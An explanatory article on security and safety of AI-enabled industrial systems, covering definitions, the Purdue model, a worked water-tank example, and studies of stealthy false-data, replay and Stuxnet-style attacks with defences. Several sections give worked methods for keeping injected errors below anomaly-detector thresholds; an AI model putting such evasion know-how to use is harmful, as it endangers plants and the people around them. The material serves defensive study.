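# Information security and cybersecurity for AI-enabled physical systems: confidentiality, integrity, availability and platform risks

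## Information security, cybersecurity and AI in physical systems

Information security is the protection of information, in any form, against unauthorised disclosure, alteration or loss of access. Its three traditional goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Cybersecurity is the protection of connected systems, and of the people and things that depend on them, against attack, though some bodies treat the term as a synonym for information security and others as a branch of it. Both disciplines developed around computers that stored and sent records. Computers now also run pumps, power stations, vehicles and robots, and some of these machines' software includes an AI model, a program that has learned its behaviour from data. Tampering with such machines can have physical effects, such as a pump flooding a street, whereas tampering with a payroll system mostly harms finances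 and trust.

The engineers who build such machines have their own discipline, safety, which deals with physical harm from any cause, including worn bearings and honest mistakes. An attack on a machine therefore concerns several professions that do not share a vocabulary.

### The three goals

The threefold division dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial on multi-user computers, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sorted security violations into three kinds and credited the scheme to earlier specialists such as Anderson. In an unauthorised release, someone reads information and takes advantage of it. This includes an intruder who infers some of the content from patterns of use alone. In an unauthorised modification, someone changes stored information, possibly without being able to see it. In an unauthorised denial of use, someone stops a legitimate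 user from reaching information, whether by crashing the system or, in one of the tutorial's examples, by firing a bullet into the computer.

"Unauthorised" here means contrary to the wishes of the operator who controls the information, so an otherwise legitimate user can be an intruder. The scheme counts physical damage, such as that from the bullet, as harm to a computer, but it has no separate category for harm that a computer does to its surroundings.

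The usual modern definitions come from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. The draft of their current overview standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), defines information security as the preservation of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Confidentiality means that the information does not become available to unauthorised people, entities or processes. Integrity is "accuracy and completeness". Availability means that an authorised party can reach the information and use it on demand. The finished edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in July 2026. According to its foreword, it is no longer a terminology document. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27000*, a consultancy's commentary, counts twelve defined terms in it, whereas earlier editions had dozens.

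Integrity has the least settled meaning of these terms. The US standards institute NIST defines it as guarding against improper modification or destruction. Nine security agencies from seven countries adopted that wording in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance on AI in industrial plants that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with its partners. If dirt on a level sensor makes it read 20 cm too high, the reading has lost its integrity under the ISO/IEC definition because it is inaccurate. Under NIST's definition, it has arguably kept its integrity because nobody modified anything. The narrower sense, in which integrity means that only authorised parties change the information, separates attacks from faults. This distinction is useful for machines because an attack needs to be investigated,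 while a dirty sensor only needs cleaning.

NIST defines availability as "timely and reliable access" to information, and timeliness matters more in a plant than in an office. A clerk can wait an hour for a file, but a measurement that reaches a controller an hour late is effectively useless.

### Whether cybersecurity protects more than information

In *From information security to cyber security*, von Solms and van Niekerk (2013) argued that cybersecurity is more than another name for information security, and that some incidents involve no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. They distinguished the fields by the asset each protects. In the security of information and communication technology (ICT), the asset is the equipment. In information security, the asset is the information, including what people write on paper or tell each other, and the equipment is one of the weak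 points through which a threat can reach it. In cybersecurity, the assets are people and their interests, from household appliances to national infrastructure, and the information itself is one of the weak points. On their account, harm to people is always indirect in information security, whereas a cyber attack can harm them directly.

Four scenarios carry the case:

- A bully torments someone online. Nobody has stolen, altered or blocked any information, and the victim suffers all the same.
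- An intruder gets into a home automation system and turns off the hot water as a prank, or turns off the alarm in order to burgle the house.
- People share films and music illegally, and the owner of the rights loses income.
- Terrorists or an enemy state attack critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, and society loses a service it lives on.

Some of the scenarios are stronger than others. Bullying seems to fall outside the three goals. Illegal copying is less clear, since Saltzer and Schroeder had counted the unauthorised use of a proprietary program as a kind of unauthorised release. The burglar who switches off an alarm changes a setting without authority, which is an ordinary breach of integrity. In the grid case, von Solms and van Niekerk accept that integrity or availability is also lost, and say that the loss of service is an additional harm. They also write that in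 all four scenarios the compromise of information leads directly to the harm, which is hard to reconcile with what they say about bullying.

For machines, their conclusion is sounder than some of their examples. Confidentiality, integrity and availability can usually describe an attack on a machine, but they do not measure what the machine does next or whom it affects.

ISO and IEC have come close to the same position. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), a technical specification on the concepts of cybersecurity, defines it as the "safeguarding of people, society, organizations and nations from cyber risks", where safeguarding means keeping those risks tolerable. Yet its introduction describes cybersecurity as the management of information security risks when the information is in digital form, which suggests that cybersecurity is a branch of information security. The definition of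 cyberspace narrows the scope further, because it covers digital environments that cross public infrastructure such as the internet and leaves out networks with no outside connection. A pump station on a closed network would therefore be outside cyberspace until someone installed a remote link.

Other bodies treat information security as the broader term. ERA's *Information security*, a terminology entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces a railway quality standard's note that information security includes cybersecurity. PANELFIT's *Cybersecurity*, from a European project on the ethics and law of information technology, confines cybersecurity to the technical side of information security. EASA's *Does information have to be protected only from digital threats* explains that the EU's aviation safety agency chose "information security" for the name of its industry rules because,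 unlike "cybersecurity", the term also covers analogue threats.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the route of an attack is separated from its victim. Neither field contains the other, because information security covers more routes of attack, while cybersecurity, as von Solms and van Niekerk use the term, covers more kinds of victim. A thief who photographs a paper pumping schedule breaches information security without attacking anything digital, and a householder whose cellar is flooded by an attack falls under cybersecurity. The loose terminology still has practical consequences. *Toward a Better Understanding of "Cybersecurity"*, a 2021 comment on the term, argues that without a proper definition it is hard to know what being secure would mean or which measures would achieve it.

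### Safety, and who answers for the harm

CISA and its partners use "security", "information security" and "cybersecurity" interchangeably to mean the protection of information and information systems. They reserve "safety" for protection from physical harm, citing NIST's definition of it as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. Their examples of systems that can cause such harm include the controls for dams, wastewater plants and road traffic.

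Safety and security overlap, but they are not the same. A security breach may not put anyone in immediate danger, as when a competitor copies a plant's drawings. Equipment can also become dangerous without an attacker, as when a pump's electrical contacts weld shut. Many of the AI risks on the agencies' list also involve no attacker. A model may become less accurate as the plant changes, which is known as drift. False alarms may wear operators out, or operators may lose the skill of running equipment by hand. Authorized commands can also be unsafe. If an AI model has permission to recommend a setting and an engineer has permission to accept it, a ruinous setting can reach the machine without any breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

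The choice of terms determines which harms count. In the ISO/IEC draft, information security matters because the organisation can suffer if information leaks, loses its integrity or is unavailable when needed, and the organisation ideally treats a risk until it finds the risk acceptable. The neighbour's flooded cellar counts there to the extent that it affects the organisation's objectives, for example through a lawsuit or a fine. Von Solms and van Niekerk count the cellar in its own right. The nine agencies also count it, under safety, whether an attacker or a rusty valve caused the flood. Covering both causes helps anyone responsible for a machine, but it may leave a gap between departments if the security staff regard the flood as a safety matter and the safety engineers have never planned for an adversary.

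Responsibility is divided in the same way. ISO and IEC give each risk an owner, a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage it. For an AI system in a plant, several parties could fill that role. CISA and its partners tell the plant's owners and operators to settle roles with the maker of the AI system, the supplier of the industrial equipment and any integrator or service provider. They add that "humans are responsible for functional safety", the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly. *Cybersecurity and information security* (von Solms and von Solms, 2018) aims to define cybersecurity and its governance simply enough to show company directors what they are accountable for. In public policy, *What kind of cyber security?*, a study of rival approaches to the field, links the approach that decision-makers choose to the values they promote and to how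 responsibilities are divided among the parties. In European aviation, the choice of term helps determine how far a legal duty extends.

### Machines under computer control

A cyber-physical system uses computers to sense and act on a physical process. It does this through control loops, in which a sensor measures the process, a computer works out a command, an actuator such as a motor or valve carries it out, and the sensor measures the result. A thermostat and boiler form a small control loop, and a self-driving car contains many.

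Industry more often uses the term operational technology (OT), as opposed to office IT. NIST counts as OT any programmable equipment that senses or changes its physical surroundings, either directly or through other devices it controls. Its examples include industrial control systems as well as building management, fire control and door locks. The typical OT computer is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial machine that reads sensors and switches equipment on and off.

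Engineers commonly map a plant's devices and networks with the Purdue Model, which arranges them in levels from 0 (the physical process) to 5 (the company's business network). CISA and its partners used the model to show where plants already use AI or might use it.

| Purdue level | What belongs there | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Mainly a source of data for training predictive models |
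| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small, ready-trained models inside some modern controllers, for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians, which store past measurements | Predictions of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
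| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT | AI agents and large language models for business workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including the detection of threats |

That last column contains two very different kinds of software. The predictive models at levels 0 to 3 are machine-learning systems with a narrow job, such as estimating from vibration data when a bearing will fail. Large language models, which respond to requests in ordinary language, typically stay at levels 4 and 5 and work on data exported from the plant. AI agents, which can start actions on their own, also appear at those levels. The agencies' broadest use of "AI" also includes rule-based automation, such as the ladder logic engineers have long used to program PLCs, but their advice focuses on the learned systems because these raise harder safety and security questions.

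The arrangement is sensible because people have less time to catch a program's mistakes the closer it sits to the physical process. The agencies advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a human in the loop, and they say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. However, a program's level on the map shows only where it sits, not how far its influence extends. A model at level 3 that only recommends settings still determines how a pump runs if operators accept whatever it recommends. Suppliers are also building AI into the devices themselves, and some of those devices may need an internet connection to work.

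### The platform and its risks

The platform that carries an AI model consists of the machine itself, its sensors and controllers, the firmware (software built into a device), the operating system, the network links and the service that delivers updates. Platform risk is the chance and size of harm from a weakness in any of these, rather than in the data or the model. An update service that accepts software from an impostor is a platform risk even if the impostor uses it to replace the model, because the weakness is in the service.

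Neither "platform" nor "platform risk" has a settled meaning. A software company may use "platform" to mean a cloud service on which customers build their own products, while a defence engineer may use it to mean the aircraft or vehicle that carries a sensor or weapon. In business, "platform risk" often means the risk of depending on another firm's service, which may change its terms or close. This commercial risk is also a technical one when a machine cannot run without its supplier's servers.

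Even the definition of "risk" varies. CISA and its partners follow NIST in defining it as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. The ISO/IEC draft formally defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", without specifying whose objectives. The first definition is a better starting point for a machine that can hurt bystanders, provided that the magnitude includes harm to them.

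Much of the nine agencies' advice concerns the platform, though they do not treat it as a separate category. They warn that AI can require extra hardware and software, which gives attackers more targets, and that it may open new routes into the plant from the internet. They advise buyers to ask whether a supplier's product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud.

### A water tank

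A small invented plant brings these parts together. A tank with straight sides and a floor area of 50 square metres supplies a town, which draws 0.05 cubic metres of water a second. When the pump runs, it adds 0.10 cubic metres a second. A sensor measures the level and a PLC switches the pump on at 2.0 m and off at 3.0 m. The level changes at a rate equal to inflow minus demand, divided by the floor area:

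(0.10 − 0.05) / 50 = 0.001 metres a second, or 6 cm a minute.

With the pump off, inflow is zero and the level falls at the same 6 cm a minute. Filling from 2.0 m to 3.0 m and draining back to 2.0 m each take 16 minutes 40 seconds, so a full cycle takes a little over half an hour.

| Level | What happens there | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | The tank overflows | 16 min 40 s from 3.0 m, pump on |
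| 3.6 m | An independent float switch stops the pump | 10 min from 3.0 m, pump on |
| 3.0 m | The PLC turns the pump off | 16 min 40 s from 2.0 m, pump on |
| 2.0 m | The PLC turns the pump on | 16 min 40 s from 3.0 m, pump off |
| 0.5 m | Low limit, below which the supply is no longer dependable | 25 min from 2.0 m, pump off |

An AI model forecasts the town's demand and proposes switching levels for the pump. Before a busy morning, it might propose filling to 3.3 m, which would cut the time between the normal stopping point and the float switch from ten minutes to five. The model's vendor has a remote link to the site. On the Purdue map, the sensor and pump are at level 0, the PLC is at level 1, the operator's screen is at level 2 and the model is at level 3, while the vendor connects from outside the plant. The model's platform includes the computer it runs on, the sensor at its input,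 the PLC at its output and the vendor's link.

If an intruder changes the upper switching level from 3.0 m to 5.0 m, the information security failure is a loss of integrity in one number. The PLC applies the new setting and keeps the pump running until the float switch trips, ten minutes after the level passes 3.0 m. Without that switch, the tank would start to overflow less than seven minutes later, spilling three cubic metres a minute into its surroundings. An assessment captures this harm only if it includes people and property. The float switch works just as well if the model proposes 5.0 m by mistake and an operator accepts it, because it responds to the water level regardless of who set the number.

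It protects only against high levels, though. If the pump stays off when the level reaches 2.0 m, the tank will fall to its low limit 25 minutes later, and no independent device will start the pump.

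## Integrity: how false data moves a physical process

An intruder can flood the street below the water tank by making the level readings that reach the PLC too low. The PLC will then keep the pump running after the water passes 3.0 m, even though its program and switching levels are unchanged. The measurement has lost its integrity, and the control loop passes the error on to the pump.

Industrial plants have long checked for bad readings, because sensors can fail even when no one tampers with them. Software predicts each reading from a model of the process and compares the prediction with the reading it receives. The difference is called the residual, and a large residual sets off an alarm. The harm false data can do therefore depends largely on how far an attacker can push the process while keeping the residual small.

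### The control loop in equations

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, wrote the loop as a set of equations, which Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a review of the field, still use with small changes. Time runs in steps numbered k. The physical process comes first:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B ũ(k) + G w(k) + F f(k)

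y(k) = C x(k) + v(k)

The state x lists the numbers that describe the process, such as the levels in several tanks. The matrix A describes how the state carries over to the next step without intervention. The equipment carries out the command ũ, and B gives its effect. The term w represents disturbances the model leaves out, and G describes how they enter. The term f represents a fault or a physical attack, such as a leak or an opened tap, and F describes where it acts. The sensor readings are y, the matrix C picks out the parts of the state that the sensors measure, and v is measurement noise.

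For the water tank, with one step a minute, the state is simply the level in metres. If ũ is 1 when the pump runs and 0 when it does not, then

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.12 ũ(k) − 0.06 + w(k).

A running pump adds 12 cm a minute, the town's usual demand removes 6 cm, and w covers any departure from the usual demand.

The controller turns readings into commands:

z(k+1) = A_c z(k) + B_c ỹ(k)

u(k) = C_c z(k) + D_c ỹ(k)

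Here ỹ is the set of readings the controller receives, u is the command it sends, and z is its memory, for example a running total of past errors. A_c and B_c determine how the memory carries over and how new readings update it. C_c and D_c determine how the memory and the latest readings produce a command. The tank's PLC is simpler and stores only whether the pump is on.

The tildes mark the two places where an attacker can interfere. If no one tampers with the network, the readings arrive as the sensors sent them, so ỹ equals y, and the pump receives the command the controller issued, so ũ equals u.

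The anomaly detector sits beside the controller and keeps its own estimate of the process:

x̂(k|k) = A x̂(k−1|k−1) + B u(k−1) + K(ỹ(k) − ŷ(k|k−1))

r(k) = V(ỹ(k) − ŷ(k|k))

A hat marks an estimate. The index before the bar is the step that the estimate describes, and the index after it is the last step whose readings were used, so ŷ(k|k−1) is the prediction of the current readings from earlier data. At each step, the detector uses the last command to project its old estimate forward, compares the predicted readings with those it received, and corrects the estimate, with K setting the strength of the correction. It then compares the received readings with ŷ(k|k), the readings that the corrected estimate implies, and weights the remaining differences by V to get the residual r.

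An alarm sounds when

‖r(k)‖ ≥ δ_r + δ_α,

where the double bars stand for the overall size of the residual. The term δ_r allows for the average residual that noise and modelling errors produce in normal operation. The term δ_α is an extra margin that keeps false alarms below a tolerable rate, α.

The detector has access only to u and ỹ, not to the command the pump received or the reading the sensor took.

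### What the attacker knows, reads and changes

False data enters the equations as an addition to the true signals:

ũ(k) = u(k) + Γᵘ bᵘ(k)

ỹ(k) = y(k) + Γʸ bʸ(k)

The b terms are the false amounts. The Γ terms are tables of zeros and ones that select the channels the attacker can write to. The letter u marks commands, and y marks readings. An attack is stealthy as long as the residual stays below the alarm threshold. It succeeds if it drives the state out of a safe region, such as the range between an empty tank and a full one.

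Teixeira and colleagues compare attackers by how much they know about the system beforehand, which data they can read during the attack, and what they can disrupt. Reading data breaches confidentiality. Disruption breaches integrity if the attacker alters data, and availability if the attacker blocks it. Prior knowledge does not correspond to any of these three security goals, though an attacker may have gained it through an earlier breach of confidentiality.

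| Attack | Prior knowledge | Data the attacker reads | What the attacker disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Readings or commands | Nothing |
| Denial of service | None | None | Blocks readings or commands |
| Replay | None for the false data itself | The channels to overwrite later | Overwrites those channels with old data |
| Bias injection | The long-run response of the loop and detector | None | Adds a constant error to some readings or commands |
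| Zero-dynamics | An exact model of the process | None | Alters commands |
| Covert | A full model of process, controller and detector | All readings and commands | Alters all readings and commands |

Eavesdropping does not change the physical process, but it can give an attacker information for a later attack. Denial of service resembles false data in that many controllers reuse the last value they received when a new one does not arrive, and that value may be out of date.

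In a bias injection attack, the attacker adds a fixed error gradually, since a sudden jump would show up in the residual. Teixeira and colleagues calculated the worst such error for a given detector, which is the one that moves the process furthest in the long run while its contribution to the residual stays within the margin δ_α. The largest hidden displacement is proportional to δ_α, so an operator who doubles the margin to avoid false alarms also doubles how far this attack can move the process undetected. In some systems the hidden displacement has no limit, because certain combinations of errors move the process without affecting the residual.

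A covert attacker sends an extra command, calculates its effect on the readings, and subtracts that effect before the readings reach the controller. At the tank, the attacker would keep the pump on after the PLC had commanded it off, and subtract another 12 cm from the reported level every minute. Anand and colleagues describe such attacks as provably undetectable when the attacker's model is exact. The proof covers only detectors that rely on the falsified data, not a float switch wired directly to the pump.

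### The four-tank experiment

Teixeira and colleagues staged four of the attacks on a laboratory rig with two upper and two lower water tanks. Each of two pumps fed one lower tank and the upper tank on the opposite side, and each upper tank drained into the lower tank beneath it. A remote computer received readings from two sensors and controlled the pumps over a wireless network with one relay. Water levels ranged from 0 to 30, and a tank was unsafe if it was empty or overflowing. The researchers set the alarm threshold at 0.40, the sum of two illustrative values, δ_r = 0.15 and δ_α = 0.25.

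| Attack | Interference | Physical result | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | From about 100 s, each reading had a 90% chance of being lost | No significant change in the levels | None |
| Replay | Old readings from sensor 2, from about 90 s to 280 s | The attacker emptied tank 4 through a tap between about 100 s and 180 s | None |
| Zero-dynamics | False commands to both pumps from about 30 s | Tank 3 was empty at about 55 s | Shortly after tank 3 emptied |
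| Bias injection | Errors in pump 1's command and sensor 1's reading from about 70 s | Tank 4 overflowed at about 225 s | None |

The replay attacker could produce the false readings without equations but had to know how the tanks connected. Water stolen from tank 4 would otherwise have flowed into tank 2, whose sensor the attacker was overwriting. A theft that affected the other sensor could have raised the residual. The attacker also kept replaying old data for about 100 seconds after closing the tap, until the real levels had recovered. Teixeira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which attackers similarly falsified level readings while pumping water out of an irrigation system.

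The zero-dynamics attack used a pattern of pump commands whose effects cancelled out at the sensors while the levels in the upper tanks moved further and further from normal. Only some processes have such a growing pattern, and the researchers had set up the rig to have one. The alarm sounded only because tank 3 ran dry and a pump reached its limit, after which the pattern no longer matched the process. Oversized pumps would have given the attacker more time.

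In the bias injection, the attacker aimed for errors of 2.15 in the pump command and −9.42 in the reading, and closed 5% of the remaining gap at each step. The overflow occurred about two and a half minutes after the start. The attacker then withdrew the errors, and the rig was back at its set point by about 350 s.

The experiment used one small rig with a hand-picked threshold, so its timings do not transfer to a real plant. But it shows that a working detector can fail to raise an alarm while a tank overflows, or raise one only after the damage is done.

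### Replay and Stuxnet

Replaying recorded sensor readings is an easy way to supply believable false data, since the process itself produced them. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the malware that attacked industrial controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs how an early version worked. The malware sat between the controller's normal program and the electrical signals from the plant. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then played them in a loop while it closed valves, which raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The normal program kept running on the old values, but its commands no longer had any effect. The operators' screens and the software alarms also received the old values.

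*Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, describes the same sequence of recording and replay. The code first waited for the plant to reach a steady state, which could take about 30 days. The wait makes sense because a 21-second loop looks normal only if the process hardly changes.

Stuxnet's later and more famous attack changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. It suspended the normal program, so any speed values in the controller's memory froze at their last normal figures. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen value would not have looked odd. Many accounts say this attack used the replay, but Langner calls that a misconception.

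Neither analysis establishes how much damage the replay made possible. McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether the early version succeeded, and Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The case is good evidence that a capable attacker built replay into a weapon for use against a real plant, but weak evidence of its physical effect.

At the water tank, an attacker would need to record a whole pump cycle, a little over half an hour, rather than 21 seconds, because the level is always moving. The PLC would then switch the pump in step with the recording, and the residual would look the same as on the day of the recording. If the town now draws 0.06 cubic metres a second instead of 0.05, the real level drops by 40 cm over each cycle and falls from 2.0 m to the low limit of 0.5 m in a little over two hours.

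### False data that fits the model

An attacker who understands the equations can calculate false readings instead of replaying recorded ones. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that such readings can leave the residual unchanged.

A grid's control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the state of the grid from its meters. In the simplified linear model that Liu and colleagues used, the relation is

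z = Hx + e.

The m meter readings are z, the n unknown state variables are x, and the meter errors are e. The state variables are voltage angles, which determine how power flows between points on the grid. The matrix H follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are more meters than unknowns, so the control centre takes the best overall fit:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

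The superscript T swaps rows and columns, and W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual is z − Hx̂, and an alarm sounds if its size exceeds a threshold τ.

Now let the attacker choose any list of errors c and add a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c.

The attacker has moved the estimate by exactly c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

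which is the old residual. If the honest readings passed the test, the false ones pass as well, however large c is.

The same thing can happen with water. Suppose a main pipe splits into two branches and all three pipes have flow meters. The branch readings should add up to the main reading. If an attacker adds 5 to one branch reading, the sum no longer matches, but adding 5 to the main reading as well makes it match again. The three meters measure two unknown flows, so there is only one independent check, and an attacker who controls any two meters can falsify their readings and still pass it.

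Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls at least m − n + 1 meters, one more than the control centre's m − n independent checks, can always find a false pattern that passes every check. Reaching that number on a large grid takes many meters, but a few well-chosen ones are often enough because each line affects only a few readings. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 buses (connection points) and 1,122 meters, ten meters were enough in most cases to put a specific error into one chosen state variable. An attacker free to choose the easiest target needed only four. Picking meters at random was far less efficient, and with 30% of them the attack was possible in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid but only about 10% on a 118-bus grid.

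### How much the attacker has to know

The derivation assumes an attacker who knows H and can write to the right meters. The longer journal version, *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), stresses that both requirements are demanding. A grid's configuration changes often as equipment fails or goes in for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are inside guarded substations. Experienced operators may notice a problem that the software misses. The linear model also becomes less accurate on large grids, which limits an attack built on it.

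Later work weakened the first requirement. In *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation*, Kim, Tong and Thomas (2014) showed that an attacker can learn the necessary patterns by watching the meters. H determines how genuine readings vary together, and false data that follows the same patterns passes the test, even if the attacker never works out H. In some cases the attacker needs to watch only part of the grid. The attacks performed well in simulations with 14 and 118 buses, including against a nonlinear estimator, for which Kim and colleagues had no theoretical guarantee.

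However, an attacker needs time to learn a grid from its measurements. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) estimates this time for the 118-bus grid, which has 490 measurements. If the attacker needs ten times as many snapshots as measurements and gets one useful snapshot a minute, learning the grid takes about 80 hours. The grid's layout may well have changed by then. The paper's method is designed for a shorter observation window.

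Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, worked out the minimum an attacker must know to construct every undetectable attack. In their linear model, each line has a flow meter. The flow on a line, multiplied by a property of the line called its reactance, gives the difference in voltage angle between its ends, and these differences must add up to zero around any closed loop. The control centre has no other way to check the readings, so it cannot check the meter on a line that belongs to no loop. The attacker therefore needs to know only the loops and the relative reactances of the lines in them.

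Li and colleagues consider it almost impossible to identify the loops from measurements alone in the more realistic nonlinear model, so their method for that model assumes that the attacker already knows the layout. A single attack requires less knowledge than the full set. Keeping the grid map secret is still worthwhile for a defender, but relying on that secrecy would be unwise.

### A slow drift at the water tank

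An attack can go undetected even if the residual is not zero. The tank's sensor sends one reading a minute, and the PLC acts on these readings. The detector predicts each reading from the previous one, adding 6 cm if the pump is on and subtracting 6 cm if it is off. It calculates the residual before correcting its estimate, as Anand and colleagues do. An alarm sounds if a reading differs from its prediction by 5 cm or more.

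The attacker begins when the level is 2.0 m and the pump has just started. The first reading is 4.9 cm too low, the second 9.8 cm too low, and so on. Each reading is only 4.9 cm below its prediction, because the prediction starts from the previous false reading. After 21 readings, the real level is 3.26 m but the reported level is 2.23 m. Once the error exceeds 1 m, even a full tank appears to be below 3.0 m, so the PLC does not stop the pump.

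The detector could calculate the level from the pump commands alone, but small errors in the assumed demand would then accumulate. If the town drew 10% more than usual, the calculated level would be wrong by 36 cm after an hour.

A cumulative-sum alarm keeps the correction and adds up the mismatches. Let d(k) be the number of centimetres by which a reading falls short of its prediction. The running sum is

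S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + d(k) − 1),

and an alarm sounds when it reaches 10 cm. The 1 cm is an allowance for ordinary error, and a second sum does the same for readings that are too high. The 4.9 cm drift now adds 3.9 cm to the sum each minute and triggers the alarm at the third reading, when the error is still under 15 cm.

To stay hidden, the attacker has to add error more slowly. At 1.1 cm a reading, the sum grows by only 0.1 cm each time, and the error passes 1 m at the 91st reading, when the sum is 9.1 cm. No other pattern reaches 1 m in fewer readings, because the hidden error after n readings must be less than n + 10 cm, which keeps it under 100 cm through the 90th reading.

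| | Plain alarm at 5 cm | Cumulative-sum alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Drift per reading | 4.9 cm | 1.1 cm |
| Readings until the error passes 1 m | 21 | 91 |
| Float switch stops the pump | After 26 min 40 s, during the first fill | After about 57 min, during the second fill |
| Overflow if there were no float switch | After 33 min 20 s | After about 93 min, during the third fill |

The float switch prevents the overflow in both cases, and when it trips, it also exposes the attack. The PLC is still commanding the pump to run, so the detector predicts a rise of 6 cm a minute, but the level is falling by 6 cm a minute. Either alarm goes off within two readings, unless the attacker also starts faking a rising level.

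The cumulative sum gives the operators about an extra hour, but it can also cause false alarms. An allowance of 1 cm a minute covers demand up to about one-sixth above normal. On a morning with higher demand, the level rises more slowly than predicted, just as it appears to during the attack, and the alarm will eventually sound even though there is no attack. A larger allowance would stop the false alarms but would also let the attacker move faster.

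### Sensors, authentication and test signals

The most direct defence is another sensor. Kim and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that an attack on a grid can be perfectly hidden only if the uncompromised sensors cannot determine the grid's state by themselves. One uncompromised level sensor is enough to determine the tank's level, so a second sensor that the attacker cannot reach would reveal the drift as soon as the error exceeded the normal disagreement between the two. Measurements of different quantities can also serve as checks on each other. Anand and colleagues give the example of an electric motor whose speed and torque have to fit a known curve, so an attacker who alters only the speed reading is easy to catch. The number of extra channels an attacker must control can then measure the difficulty of an attack.

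Multiple sensors also have to be independent of one another. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet altered the calibration of the pressure sensors at Natanz so that any pressure registered as normal. The same method worked on several other sensors because they used the same products and logic. Two level sensors of the same make, on one network and with one maintenance password, could likewise fail together.

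The system also needs a sound rule for deciding which sensor to distrust. Kim and colleagues describe a "data framing" attack that deliberately sets off the alarm. The false data makes an uncompromised meter appear to be the most faulty, so the software discards it, and the remaining readings agree with each other but are wrong. Stopping automatic filling and sending someone to check the tank would be safer than letting software choose which sensor to trust.

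Message authentication protects readings as they cross the network. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each reading, and the receiver rejects any reading whose code does not match. If each message also includes a counter or the time, the receiver can detect an old message that is sent again. Anand and colleagues caution that cryptographic methods can add delays and rounding errors, which can destabilise some control loops. A delay of a few milliseconds would not matter in a system that takes one reading a minute.

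Authentication proves where a reading came from, but not that it is true. If someone shifts a sensor's calibration or lets water into the pipe where the sensor measures pressure, the sensor will attach a valid authentication code to a false level reading. The early version of Stuxnet would also have evaded a check on network messages, because it replaced the values inside the controller after they had arrived.

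Replay attacks can be detected because old data cannot respond to new events. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that adds a small random signal, called a watermark, to the controller's commands. The watermark leaves traces in real readings that are missing from replayed ones. At the tank, the PLC could switch the pump off for one randomly chosen minute during a fill. The real level would fall by 6 cm in that minute, but a recording would probably show a rise of 6 cm, and the 12 cm mismatch would set off either alarm.

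The test signal disturbs the process it protects. Each minute the pump is off leaves the tank 12 cm lower than it would otherwise be and adds wear to the pump's switchgear. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice of signal as a trade-off between detection and control performance. In *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues (2022) designed the signal and the controller together to reduce the loss of control performance, and demonstrated the method on a simplified three-tank chemical system. Watermarks work best against an attacker who only has recordings. An attacker who can read the commands as they are sent and has a good model of the process can add the expected response to the false readings.

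### Learned anomaly detectors

All of these alarms depend on a model of normal behaviour. Many plants have no good equations for such a model, but they have years of records from which a detector can learn one. Some learned detectors predict the next readings and raise an alarm when the error is large, which is the residual test with a learned prediction. Others learn to distinguish normal data from examples of attacks. For power grids, researchers also use graph neural networks, which account for how the measuring points connect.

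In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested ten learned detectors against an attacker with limited access. They simulated the 300-bus grid using a year of hourly demand from PJM, a US grid operator, with synthetic loads at the individual buses. Only some buses had sensors, and the attacker controlled 10%, 30%, 60% or all of the sensors. The attacker could read past and present data from those sensors but had no map of the grid and no access to the detectors.

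The attack first used the recorded data to estimate how power readings vary with voltage. It then trained two neural networks against each other, one to produce false readings and the other to distinguish them from real ones. This training pushed the first network towards more realistic output. The estimated relationships between power and voltage kept the false readings roughly consistent with one another.

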